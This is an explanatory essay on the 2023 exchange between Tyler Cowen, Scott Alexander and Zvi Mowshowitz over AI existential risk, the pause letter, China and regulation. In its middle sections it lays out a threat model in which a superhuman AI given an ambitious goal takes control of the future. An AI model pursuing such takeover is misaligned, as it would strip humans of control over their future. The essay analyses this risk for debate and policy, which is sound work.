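# Scott Alexander's and Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Tyler Cowen on AI risk and policy

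## What did Tyler Cowen argue, and who answered him?

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen published a blog post arguing that nobody can foresee what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world, and that the United States should go ahead with it anyway. Several writers who fear that AI could end human life answered him, among them the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The debate continued through June on blogs, in newspaper columns and on a podcast. It began with how likely a catastrophe is and soon turned to whether governments could do anything useful about one.

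The debate is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A world where people survive but machines make every important decision would count. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2023) distinguishes this from the fear that AI will spread falsehoods or take jobs, and thinks the two call for very different responses. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Both sides are mostly arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and much less about the chatbots of 2023.

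### The three writers

Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University and has written the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since 2003. His book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that American growth had slowed because easy gains, such as those from cheap land and mass education, had run out. *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) argued that long-run economic growth is a moral imperative. He is a libertarian who wants a capable state, and he sees new technology as the main way lives improve.

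Alexander began the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. Both have been meeting places for the rationalists, a loose community that is devoted to clear reasoning and took up AI risk early. He favors technological progress. In *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, he calls the slowdown in progress since about 1970 a "great historical tragedy" and estimates that people would otherwise be twice as rich. He ends his answer to Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), with a joke at his own side's expense, writing that America excels at "strangling innovation" and has at last met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators can solve.

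Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which covers AI week by week at great length. He is also the unpaid chief executive of Balsa Research, a small think tank that drafts reforms in neglected areas of policy. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, Mowshowitz (2023) announced that its first major project would be the repeal of the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for vessels built, owned and crewed by Americans. In *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025), Balsa planned to keep working on maritime policy.

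Mowshowitz is close to an ally of Cowen on most questions. He wants more houses, more clean energy, quicker trials of new medicines and fewer permission requirements for nearly everything. He took a similar view of the AI of the day, judging the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable and expecting great things from it. He calls the usual complaint that regulation misfires and stifles innovation ["usually highly accurate"]. He makes an exception for machines more intelligent than people, because he thinks such a machine stops being a tool and starts to decide what happens. In that case, he writes in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, slowing progress "could be exactly what we need". Cowen therefore cannot attribute their disagreement to a general dislike of progress. Nor can Mowshowitz easily dismiss Cowen's distrust of regulators, since he shares most of it.

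### Cowen's argument, step by step

Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on 27 March 2023. It is a short, loose essay, and the numbering here is a reconstruction.

1. **Americans have lived without radical technological change.** Two conditions have held for Cowen's whole life: American dominance over much of the world, which kept Americans physically safe, and the absence of any truly radical new technology. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history".
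2. **That is ending.** AI is a transformational advance, so the second condition is about to fail. The first may fail as well, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan.
3. **Nobody foresaw the effects of earlier technologies.** People at the start of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had no real idea what would follow. Forecasters can manage the short term, imperfectly. Past that, Cowen says, no one is any good at it, and he names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist he files under "extreme pessimists".
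4. **So every specific AI scenario is unlikely.** Cowen calls this stance radical agnosticism. Catastrophe is one scenario among a great many, all of them distant, and its place on the list "simply should not impress you very much".
5. **No option of continued stasis exists.** The calm of the past decades will end whatever anyone decides about AI, so people will face radical uncertainty either way.
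6. **Cooperation with China is not available.** Countries that cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine will not agree to restrain AI. If America waits, it gets what Cowen calls a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.
7. **AI brings large benefits and may extend American leadership.** It makes intelligence more freely available and could help against other existential risks. Americans are ahead in AI, so it may also prolong their dominance a little, which Cowen considers critically important.
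8. **So go ahead.** "We should take the plunge", he writes, and adds that in a sense Americans already have, because they built a decentralised society that allows such things.

The third step depends both on ignorance and on Cowen's view that the unforeseen results were good on balance. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also carried the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen mentions the religious wars of the seventeenth century alongside these. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat", and would take fire too.

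Alongside the fourth step, Cowen makes a separate argument about the people who worry. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is much easier to tell than one in which a complicated future hangs together. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow gloomier the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. At some point, Cowen says, your inner Hayekian or Popperian has to pull you away. (The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper both doubted that anyone can know enough to predict or plan the course of a society.) This is why he declines to argue with the pessimists on their own terms, and why he is so dismissive of nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, the forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. His argument is clever and probably has some truth in it, but it is only a reason to lower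 the pessimists' estimates, and it doesn't show by how much. Someone who has checked a particular premise and found it sound has little reason to drop it on these grounds.

Cowen expects readers to raise the obvious objection to the fifth step: would you board a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land? He answers that we don't have the option of staying on the ground, so the question becomes whether "we at least get something for our trouble" rather than whether to go ahead.

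The fifth step is weaker than it looks, though, because a country could enter a turbulent period and still choose to build its most dangerous AI systems slowly. Cowen rules out that choice in the sixth step, where he claims that rivals would not slow down too, but he spends only a few sentences on this claim. He also gives a reason to press on that doesn't involve China. He suggests that a civilisation that turns away from more intelligence lacks self-confidence and might perish even without AI. This is a judgement about what sort of society is worth having, and it will do little to persuade readers who don't share it.

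### Two claims in one post

Cowen's post argues that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" and that America should proceed. He bases the first claim on steps three and four, and the second mainly on steps five to seven.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and still want America to build advanced AI first, because they think a rival would otherwise build it with less care. Someone else might put the chance at 1 percent and still oppose building it. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Cowen calls the risk "distant" but gives no number, so a reader cannot tell from the post what level of risk he would consider too high.

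Alexander disputes almost only Cowen's claim about probability. Mowshowitz disputes both that claim and the one about the decision, and he treats China as a separate question from how dangerous AI is. Other readers cared mostly about the decision. When The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted Cowen's essay in early May 2023, its editor introduced it as an argument that nobody can or will stop AI, so the remaining question is how to harness it.

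Cowen does not separate the two claims, and they are in some tension. If all specific futures are unlikely, the pleasant ones are unlikely too, and he accepts this, writing that "All the possibilities are distant". Yet he also expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. The most charitable reading is that he bases his optimism on the overall record of past inventions, not on any particular forecast. This is consistent, provided AI is the same kind of invention as fire and the printing press.

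### What Cowen conceded

Cowen expects AI to panic many people and disorient the rest, with "great upheavals in our fortunes", and he accepts that the total amount of bad disruption will be high. He describes nearly all the reactions he sees, including those of the optimists, as ways of coping. He favours constructive work on alignment as an ordinary part of improving a technology, and he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, the grant programme he founded in 2018. He does not say that the danger is zero, but he objects to treating existential risk as a major concern that should govern policy.

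By June Cowen was firmer about the danger, remarking in passing in his Bloomberg column *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong* (2023) that he does not think the current trajectory of AI poses an extinction risk. One can reconcile this with "distant possibility", since extinction is narrower than existential risk and the current trajectory is only one possible future. Still, it is odd for a radical agnostic to be this definite, and he gives no argument for the claim there.

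Cowen later argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it over time. In America, many of those parts are governmental or depend on government subsidies, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. So he can expect a transformation while expecting much of the economy to lag behind it. He remains interested in the transformation. In *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), the blog New Savanna reported on his new monograph about the rise and decline of marginalism in economics, which has "the Pending AI Revolution" in its title.

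### The exchange from March to June 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an essayist on AI, also replied to Cowen. His *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* rejected both shutting AI down and simply pressing ahead with it, and called for a crash programme on alignment. Mowshowitz kept replying the longest, and within days he called Cowen the "de facto opposition leader" against a pause.

- **27 March:** Cowen posts "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history".
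- **28 March:** The pause letter is in circulation. In it the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asks AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous, in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), counts more than 1,100 signatures by that night.
- **Last days of March:** Mowshowitz answers Cowen's post passage by passage. Alexander publishes "MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Cowen responds to the pause letter in *The permanent pause?* (2023), and Mowshowitz covers both the letter and Cowen's response in "On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter".
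- **3 April:** Bloomberg runs Cowen's column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023).
- **Early May:** The Free Press reprints Cowen's March post.
- **15 May:** The podcast EconTalk releases its interview with Cowen, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issues a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman is among the signers, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.
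- **Start of June:** Cowen answers that statement in "What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong".
- **June:** Mowshowitz publishes "The Dial of Progress", and on 27 June he discusses it in an EconTalk interview (2023).

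## Does not knowing what AI will do make it safe?

Alexander's reply to Cowen, posted on Astral Codex Ten, is almost entirely about the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says people had long reasoned the same way about when powerful AI would arrive, treating "nobody knows when" as if it meant "not soon". Then GPT-4 arrived, and he thinks it sort of counts as an AGI.

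Cowen never wrote the second line in that form. Alexander quotes Cowen on the printing press and on "distant" possibilities, then his call to take the plunge, but skips the paragraphs in between, where Cowen argues that the old stasis will end anyway. Alexander therefore leaves that argument unanswered and can establish at most that ignorance about AI is no reason to call the risk small.

### Base rates and missing proof

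Alexander would normally state the strongest version of an opponent's argument before answering it. He admits that he has trouble finding one for Cowen's argument, and he tries three possible versions.

The first argument uses base rates, or how often something has happened in similar past cases. On this argument, humanity has survived everything so far, so only a strong argument should move anyone from a very low estimate of the risk, and nobody has one when so much is uncertain. Alexander replies with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect from it, but that wouldn't lead them to conclude it was harmless. He says there is no base rate for machines more intelligent than people, just as there is none for such ships.

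One can always make up a base rate, but the result depends on the reference class, the set of past cases one chooses to count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent. But Alexander says that about a dozen times, an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* produced *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. That suggests a risk of about 100 percent. People on LessWrong call trading base rates like this "reference class tennis" and advise against it. Choosing one class over another requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't made one.

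The successor species are a much weaker reference class than the inventions. No species designed the next one, and the fossil record doesn't show that each new species killed off the one before it. They still work as a counterexample, though, and the inventions are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of those hundred inventions had carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, people would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all (0.99 to the power of 100), so their survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

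The starship example is also flawed because it doesn't involve total uncertainty. The ship is frightening because people already know that its builders can cross interstellar space and humans can't. Cowen and his critics disagree precisely about whether AI is like the starship, since people build AI systems themselves, a step at a time, and can test them along the way.

Alexander also answers a version of Cowen's argument in which you have to put a danger's chance at zero if you can't prove it. He compares this to early advice about the coronavirus. Doctors found that nobody had studied whether it spread between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it did. There was no evidence against it either, and the virus turned out to spread that way. Alexander says that without proof you have to make a best guess, usually from base rates. For example, he doubts that an untested drug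 cures cancer because most things don't. He is right, but Cowen's post doesn't put the chance at zero. Alexander's reply applies better to Cowen's request in May for a formal model from people worried about AI.

### Counting futures

Alexander reads Cowen's post mostly as an argument from counting, in which if there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, its chance is 1 percent. He objects that the futures on such a list need not be equally likely, or even equally specific. In his starship example, the aliens might want to study us, sell us their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus, and by adding more possibilities an imaginative person could get the chance that they kill everyone below half a percent. Mowshowitz makes much the same objection, that you can't call every future equally distant and then divide the futures up however you like.

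The probabilities people assign when they don't know what AI will do depend on how they divide up the possible outcomes. As a made-up example, suppose advanced AI has 100 possible outcomes, and humans lose control in 20 of them, one of which is extinction. Someone who knows nothing else might give all 100 the same weight, which makes the chance of losing control 20%. They might instead sort the outcomes into two groups, "humans keep control" and "humans do not", and give each group the same weight, which makes it 50%. They might also use three groups.

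| What gets equal weight | Chance of extinction | Chance that humans lose control (including extinction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 100 outcomes | 1% | 20% |
| Humans keep control; humans do not | 2.5% | 50% |
| Humans die out; humans survive without control; humans keep control | 33% | 67% |

The person knows the same amount about AI in every row. This is the standard problem with giving equal weight to cases you can't tell apart, which philosophers call the principle of indifference.

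Alexander's argument has the same problem. He writes that if you have total uncertainty about a statement, you should assign it 50 percent, and his example is "are bloxors greeblic?" This works for nonsense words, where you have no more reason to believe the statement than its denial. But the rule also gives 50 percent each to extinction, survival without control and survival with control. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to 150 percent. The rule's answer depends on which yes-or-no question someone chooses to ask, as Cowen's depends on the length of the list.

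Alexander uses this rule to argue that anyone with a figure other than 50 percent must be relying on something besides their ignorance, and should say what it is. He doesn't use it to estimate the risk from AI. I think the sound version of his argument is that ignorance alone doesn't give you any number, whether high, low or 50 percent.

 "Distant possibility" then needs a case behind it, and so does Alexander's own estimate.

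### Does Cowen owe anyone a number?

Alexander's estimate is 33 percent. He first applies it to existential risk and later in the same post to human extinction, which is narrower. It is therefore unclear how much he would add for futures where people survive but lose control. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't show how he got the figure.

Alexander complains that Cowen gives no figure for a "distant possibility", which could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander took from a survey as the median view among AI researchers. He suspects that the phrase lets Cowen avoid looking arrogant while still telling readers not to worry, and that Cowen never checked whether any one number would justify both. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites similar 2024 results from a later survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of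 whom put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Cowen could reply that researchers are no better than anyone else at seeing that far ahead, and the survey can't disprove this.

A probability given without reasons isn't much use. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks P(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's probability of catastrophe, as a figure people make up when the problem has too many parts to keep in mind. That is a fair criticism of an unexplained 33 percent, but Cowen could still have given a rough range. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* raises a similar question without using figures: are philosophers who dismiss AI risk confident that it is negligible, or do they think we should ignore it even if it isn't? Cowen's March post doesn't make clear which he means.

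### Mowshowitz's argument from the default

Arithmetic gives some support to Cowen's jibe about nine-part arguments. If each of nine steps is 90 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is only 39 percent likely, though someone who has spent years on it will probably feel more certain than that. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. This objection is the best part of Cowen's case about uncertainty, and Alexander quotes it without answering it.

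Mowshowitz does answer it. He takes several detailed stories of catastrophe seriously, but says his worry doesn't depend on them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People build systems that are more intelligent than humans, work faster and can copy themselves.
2. Somebody gives such a system an ambitious goal. In March 2023 people were already building tools to turn GPT models into agents, programs that act on their own.
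3. For almost any goal of that kind, the most reliable way to achieve it is to take control of the future. A system that is able to do this will therefore do it.
4. What humans value then survives only if the system's goal happens to protect it, and most goals don't.

Many different stories fit these steps, so refuting one of them does little to show that AI is safe. Mowshowitz compares this with predicting the effects of fire. Nobody could have foreseen history in detail, but someone could have guessed that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, and destroy much that other animals value. He adds that the Earth suits humans because human intelligence has shaped it without a rival. He thinks that truly not knowing what AI will do should make people more worried, since most of the ways a powerful system might arrange the world would not include them.

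But that last point repeats the counting mistake. Perhaps most possible minds don't care about people, but developers don't pick a mind at random. They train systems on human writing, reward behaviour they like and discard versions that behave badly. Nobody knows how well this will work on systems more capable than their makers, and counting possible minds doesn't help answer that. The point is a fair reply to Cowen, who claimed to know nothing about which futures are likelier, but it can't support a high estimate of the risk on its own.

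The other steps can fail too. AI far beyond human ability might take a very long time to build. Developers might mostly give it limited tasks. Greater intelligence might not be enough to take control from people who own the computers and have other AI systems helping them. And safeguards might hold. Mowshowitz strongly expects today's safety methods to stop working at the worst possible time, but in his reply to Cowen he mostly asserts this. If each of these four conditions has an 80 percent chance of turning out as his argument requires, the chance that all four do is 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. The argument is less fragile than a single detailed story but leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and even a 6 percent chance is hard to dismiss as "distant".

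Cowen rejects the argument at an earlier step, because he denies that anyone can know the default outcome of a technology this new. Mowshowitz is right that broad predictions are easier than detailed ones, but his historical evidence is thin. He guesses that many people in 1440 made good broad predictions about printing, but doesn't name any, and he makes his own prediction about fire already knowing what happened. Cowen can't push his objection very far either, since his own optimism is a broad prediction too.

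### The demand for a model

On EconTalk in May 2023, Cowen asked for something more specific, an "actual mathematical model" of how the world would end. The LessWrong post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* records him saying that he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had such a model, and that twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk had not produced one. He contrasted AI with COVID and climate change, for which there are many models, some of them with data. He wanted the worriers to publish their assumptions so that others could argue about them. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also passed on the show's summary of his view, that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

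Ajeya Cotra had modelled when AI might become transformative, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly it might then improve, but Cowen was asking about the step from powerful AI to catastrophe. That step is harder to model because there has been no AI takeover to learn from, whereas epidemiologists can use earlier outbreaks to estimate how fast a virus spreads. A model could still usefully set out the premises and show which of them matter most, but it couldn't establish how likely they are.

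The demand is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's March post. If nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, a model of them should not impress him, however good the mathematics. If a good model would change his mind, his agnosticism is a judgement about the arguments so far, and better arguments could overturn it. The second reading seems more sensible, but it means he can't refuse to discuss the details.

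Mowshowitz had already conceded part of this in April, before the episode came out. Responding to another writer's suggestions, he said he would love to provide models and cost-benefit analyses, but that for existential risks he had "no idea how to usefully satisfy such requests". He was also frustrated that people assume things will work out unless someone proves a particular scenario, and that when he offers a scenario as an example, they find one step they don't believe and stop worrying. Even so, he thought his side needed a standard explanation of the danger, and he dismissed the reasons people gave for not having one as excuses.

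People still make this complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with their critics but can find no standard argument to respond to. They are hardly neutral, since they wrote it for the website of Mechanize, whose work those critics say will destroy the world. Formal work has also been hard to publish. In an essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), a growth economist says journals rejected "The Economics of p(doom)", a paper written with Klaus Prettner, seven times without sending it to reviewers. This is one author's account, and the editors may have had good reasons, but it suggests that joining the scientific discussion, as Cowen advised, is harder than he made it sound.

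### What should repeated false alarms count for?

Alexander returned to uncertainty in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released as a reading on 5 December. By then several generations of AI models had come out without disaster, and some people took this as proof that the worriers were wrong. Alexander compares the people who reason this way to a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

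Alexander uses the war in Ukraine as an example. Suppose that under one theory, each new type of weapon America sends carries a 2 percent chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and under another the chance is zero. If you start with even odds and three new weapons go by without a strike, the first theory should only fall to 48.5 percent, because a warning of a small chance loses little credibility when nothing happens. If the first theory had put the chance at 50 percent each time, it would now be down to about 11 percent. Alexander says people should quickly stop trusting someone who keeps giving high chances to things that don't happen.

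He also limits the argument to dangers that grow over time. A drug becomes toxic at some dose, but there is no reason to think that each election brings a country closer to dictatorship. He thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That seems right, but he needs a much stronger claim against Cowen, because AI could become dangerous in those ways without ever threatening human control of the future. The drug comparison also ignores that developers may learn something from releasing one model that makes the next one safer, whereas a patient who survives 500 mg is no better prepared for 1,000 mg.

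Cowen has become more willing to make predictions. In a keynote summarised in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, because people will be the bottleneck. In an interview, Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he bases the half point on an earlier period when productivity rose by about that much. He says AI is far better than the technology of that time, but people's ability to adopt it limits the gains. This may turn out to be a good forecast, but it depends on his choice of reference class, and he said in 2023 that nobody was good at medium-term forecasts about radical technologies.

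Cowen has also been asking the worriers to make predictions that people could invest in. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that people worried about safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and that matters more for investors than the chance that it then kills everyone. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view looks so much like optimism here. Markets are a poor test of the extinction risk that Cowen doubts, though, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

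Forecasting has improved a great deal since 2023. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional ones about what would follow if some event happened. Cowen and his critics mostly disagree about questions of that kind.

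## Can slowing down work if others defect?

Much of Cowen's case for going ahead depends on what China would do if America slowed down. If China kept building while America held back, game theorists would call China a defector, meaning a party that breaks or refuses a cooperative arrangement for its own advantage while others keep to it.

### Does the end of stasis settle anything?

Mowshowitz accepts much of the argument about stasis in Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the Free Press version of the March essay. He saw no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew nobody who did. He also doubts that the earlier period was as calm as Cowen suggests, since Covid had already upended everyone's life.

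He doesn't think this answers the question about the aeroplane. He says he wouldn't board a plane even if he were 90 percent confident it could land. If someone told him everybody would have to fly eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety and build a different plane.

Cowen could make two decent replies to the plane analogy. First, waiting only helps if people use the time to make AI safer, and Mowshowitz admitted in the same post that nobody had a solution to alignment. Second, if an AI system could take control of the world, the first one built would put everyone at risk, so it does Americans little good to hold theirs back if China launches one a year later. This second reply depends on Cowen's claim about China.

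### Would China cooperate?

Cowen's examples of failed cooperation, such as the war in Ukraine, show that relations are bad, but enemies have still made narrow agreements. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Cowen could reply that both countries also signed the Biological Weapons Convention that year, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. Whether an agreement to slow down AI could work therefore depends largely on whether AI development is easier to monitor than a germ laboratory.

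In March 2023, Mowshowitz doubted that China could make real progress on its own rather than by imitating American work. He also argued that assuming a race with China would make the race "more intense, faster and less safe". The first reply looks much weaker now. The second is stronger, but it holds only under certain conditions, which are easier to see with some numbers.

Mowshowitz offers two probabilities, while stressing that he doesn't endorse them: a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly, and a 75 percent chance if China builds it instead. He grants that, given those numbers, America might have to go first, "with heavy hearts". He objects to people who treat the 50 percent as undefined and therefore almost zero.

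Those figures leave out a slowdown that both countries keep to. To extend them with invented numbers, suppose that a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 20 percent, and that a failed attempt would let China build first, raising the risk to 75 percent. If the chance of success is *p*, the risk from trying is 20*p* + 75(1 − *p*) percent. That is lower than the 50 percent risk from racing when *p* is above 25/55, or about 45 percent. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about whether to race. Someone who gives an agreement a 60 percent chance of holding should try for it, because the overall risk is then 42 percent. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance should race, because trying would mean a risk of 64 percent.

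The threshold also moves a lot with the cost of failure:

| Risk if the attempt fails | Trying beats racing if the chance of success is above |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 45% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 55% | 14% |

A country that catches a rival cheating early can resume its own work and lose little, but it loses the most if it finds out only after the rival has finished. Good monitoring therefore makes an agreement more likely to hold and limits the damage if it fails.

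On the original numbers, each country does best by holding back if the other holds back (20 percent against 50) and by racing if the other races (50 percent against 75). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so Mowshowitz has a point when he says that insisting China will defect makes it more likely to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so more trust wouldn't change the outcome.

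The leaders' beliefs partly determine which of these games the two countries are in. If a government thinks the risk is 1 percent no matter who builds AGI, and expects lasting power from building it first, it has little reason to hold back even if its rival does. If Chinese officials think AI is about as safe as Cowen does, he is probably right that they won't cooperate.

### What was the pause letter for?

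In its letter, the Future of Life Institute first asked AI companies to make their six-month pause public and verifiable, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

Mowshowitz backed the pause in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, although he didn't expect it to happen. He thought at most four labs could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months, so only those labs had to agree, and they could do so voluntarily.

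Training was also the easiest step to limit, because it was slow and expensive and required expertise, good data and a lot of specialised equipment. In these respects it was closer to a missile launcher than to a germ laboratory. Almost anyone could build on a model once it existed, and Mowshowitz saw almost no hope of controlling what people did with a model like Meta's Llama, which was already circulating freely. The ease of limiting training depended on the best models continuing to need huge training runs. When Altman suggested in April 2023 that the era of ever larger models was ending, Mowshowitz worried that progress would shift to better algorithms. If labs couldn't keep those secret, restraint would become much harder to enforce.

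His main reason was that a pause would give labs practice at coordinating. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often a lack of faith that anyone else will coordinate, and that labs should start before they need to, because "When it isn't too early, it is already too late." He expected the pause itself to have almost no direct effect, since labs could keep collecting data and improving their techniques, and a GPT-5 trained six months later would be nearly six months better. He used this against critics who said a pause would do terrible damage to progress.

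It is a good answer to them, but it also weakens his own case. If a lab gives up nothing by keeping a promise, its rivals learn little about what it will do when a promise requires a sacrifice. The practice would have been useful mainly for working out details, such as how to decide whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4" and who gets to check.

Mowshowitz worried most about the letter's wording, under which labs should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. He thought this was close to a ban, and that anyone who wanted a ban should ask for one. His own version would have required certainty that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk. That test is narrower, but certainty isn't obviously easier to reach than confidence. He also took seriously the worry about a hardware overhang, in which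 chips pile up during a long pause and the next training run produces a sudden jump in ability, though he didn't think six months was long enough for this to matter much.

Cowen's response, "The permanent pause?", warned that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent. Mowshowitz objected that the pause wasn't a government programme and that nobody was proposing to enforce this first step politically. He was right about the letter's first request, but the letter also says governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs can't arrange a pause quickly, and Cowen had good reason to take that seriously.

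### Did April 2023 prove Cowen wrong?

A few weeks later, Mowshowitz thought he had some evidence that a pause was possible. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and China published draft rules for generative AI that looked strict enough to cripple its own developers. Mowshowitz wrote that the biggest American lab and America's biggest rival had both done something "not entirely unlike a pause", after people had spent weeks calling one impossible. He described China as an eager partner for negotiations.

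He acknowledged that OpenAI was waiting because it wasn't ready to train GPT-5 usefully, and that Beijing mostly wanted control over what chatbots would say. Neither case involved cooperation, since each party acted in its own interest and gave nothing up in exchange for another's restraint. At most, the episode could show that labs and governments sometimes slow down for their own reasons, which might give negotiators a starting point.

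Later events mostly supported Cowen's view. China's final rules, which took effect in August 2023, were milder than the draft and did not apply to developers who didn't offer their systems to the public, so they put few limits on training. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning systems of the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

Cowen overstated his case when he went further and said that no options for international cooperation were on the table. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limited training runs, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a limit that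 hurt its interests.

### "The Dial of Progress"

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't propose a pause or a regulator, so most of Cowen's objections to the pause letter didn't apply, but he still opposed it in his Bloomberg column. Mowshowitz found the column's arguments bizarrely poor for such an intelligent writer, and thought the same of an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. In "The Dial of Progress", he tried to work out why they would make such arguments.

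Mowshowitz guesses that Cowen and others think public debate can't handle nuance. On this view, society has a single dial that sets how heavily everything is restricted, including housing, energy, medicine and AI. The best policy would be to loosen restrictions in general and make a careful exception for extinction risks, but politics can't deliver that exception. Any talk of AI danger leads to more restrictions on everything, and the resulting rules favour insiders and obstruct useful products without preventing a catastrophe. They would conclude that people who favour progress should support it in public and leave AI risk to quiet work by experts and officials.

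This is Mowshowitz's reading, and Cowen doesn't seem to have answered it publicly. Mowshowitz finds some support in an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups choose controlled infection with the coronavirus, followed by isolation. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to a weak lockdown, because "It all gets filtered through public choice" and only very blunt messages get through. Public choice is the economic study of how political incentives shape what governments do. The exchange shows that Cowen had reasoned this way about a different danger, but not that he did so about AI. Explaining an argument as a tactic can also become an excuse for not answering it.

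The idea of a single dial is also only partly accurate. Mowshowitz notes that advice about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors became more sensible during the pandemic because some people kept pushing for better advice. Rich countries held back nuclear power for decades while computing advanced quickly, which is hard to explain with one dial.

The theory does explain why each camp thinks the other is defecting. Mowshowitz thinks people who dismiss the danger with bad arguments are breaking the rules of honest debate while everyone's life is at stake. Someone who believes in the dial thinks Mowshowitz is defecting, because he wants growth and knows how regulators behave, yet keeps supplying arguments to people who would restrict everything.

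He proposed several trades:

- Both camps could openly discuss how far the dial theory is true, and what would change their minds.
- The worriers could put more of their effort into persuading labs and officials, and less into public campaigns, in return for private support.
- They could ask for large investments in safety in place of a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked a suggestion from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that every dollar spent on making AI more capable should come with a similar amount spent on keeping it from killing people.
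- They could campaign harder for housing, energy and science, while people like Cowen, who had said he was tired of discussing extinction, declined to discuss it in public.

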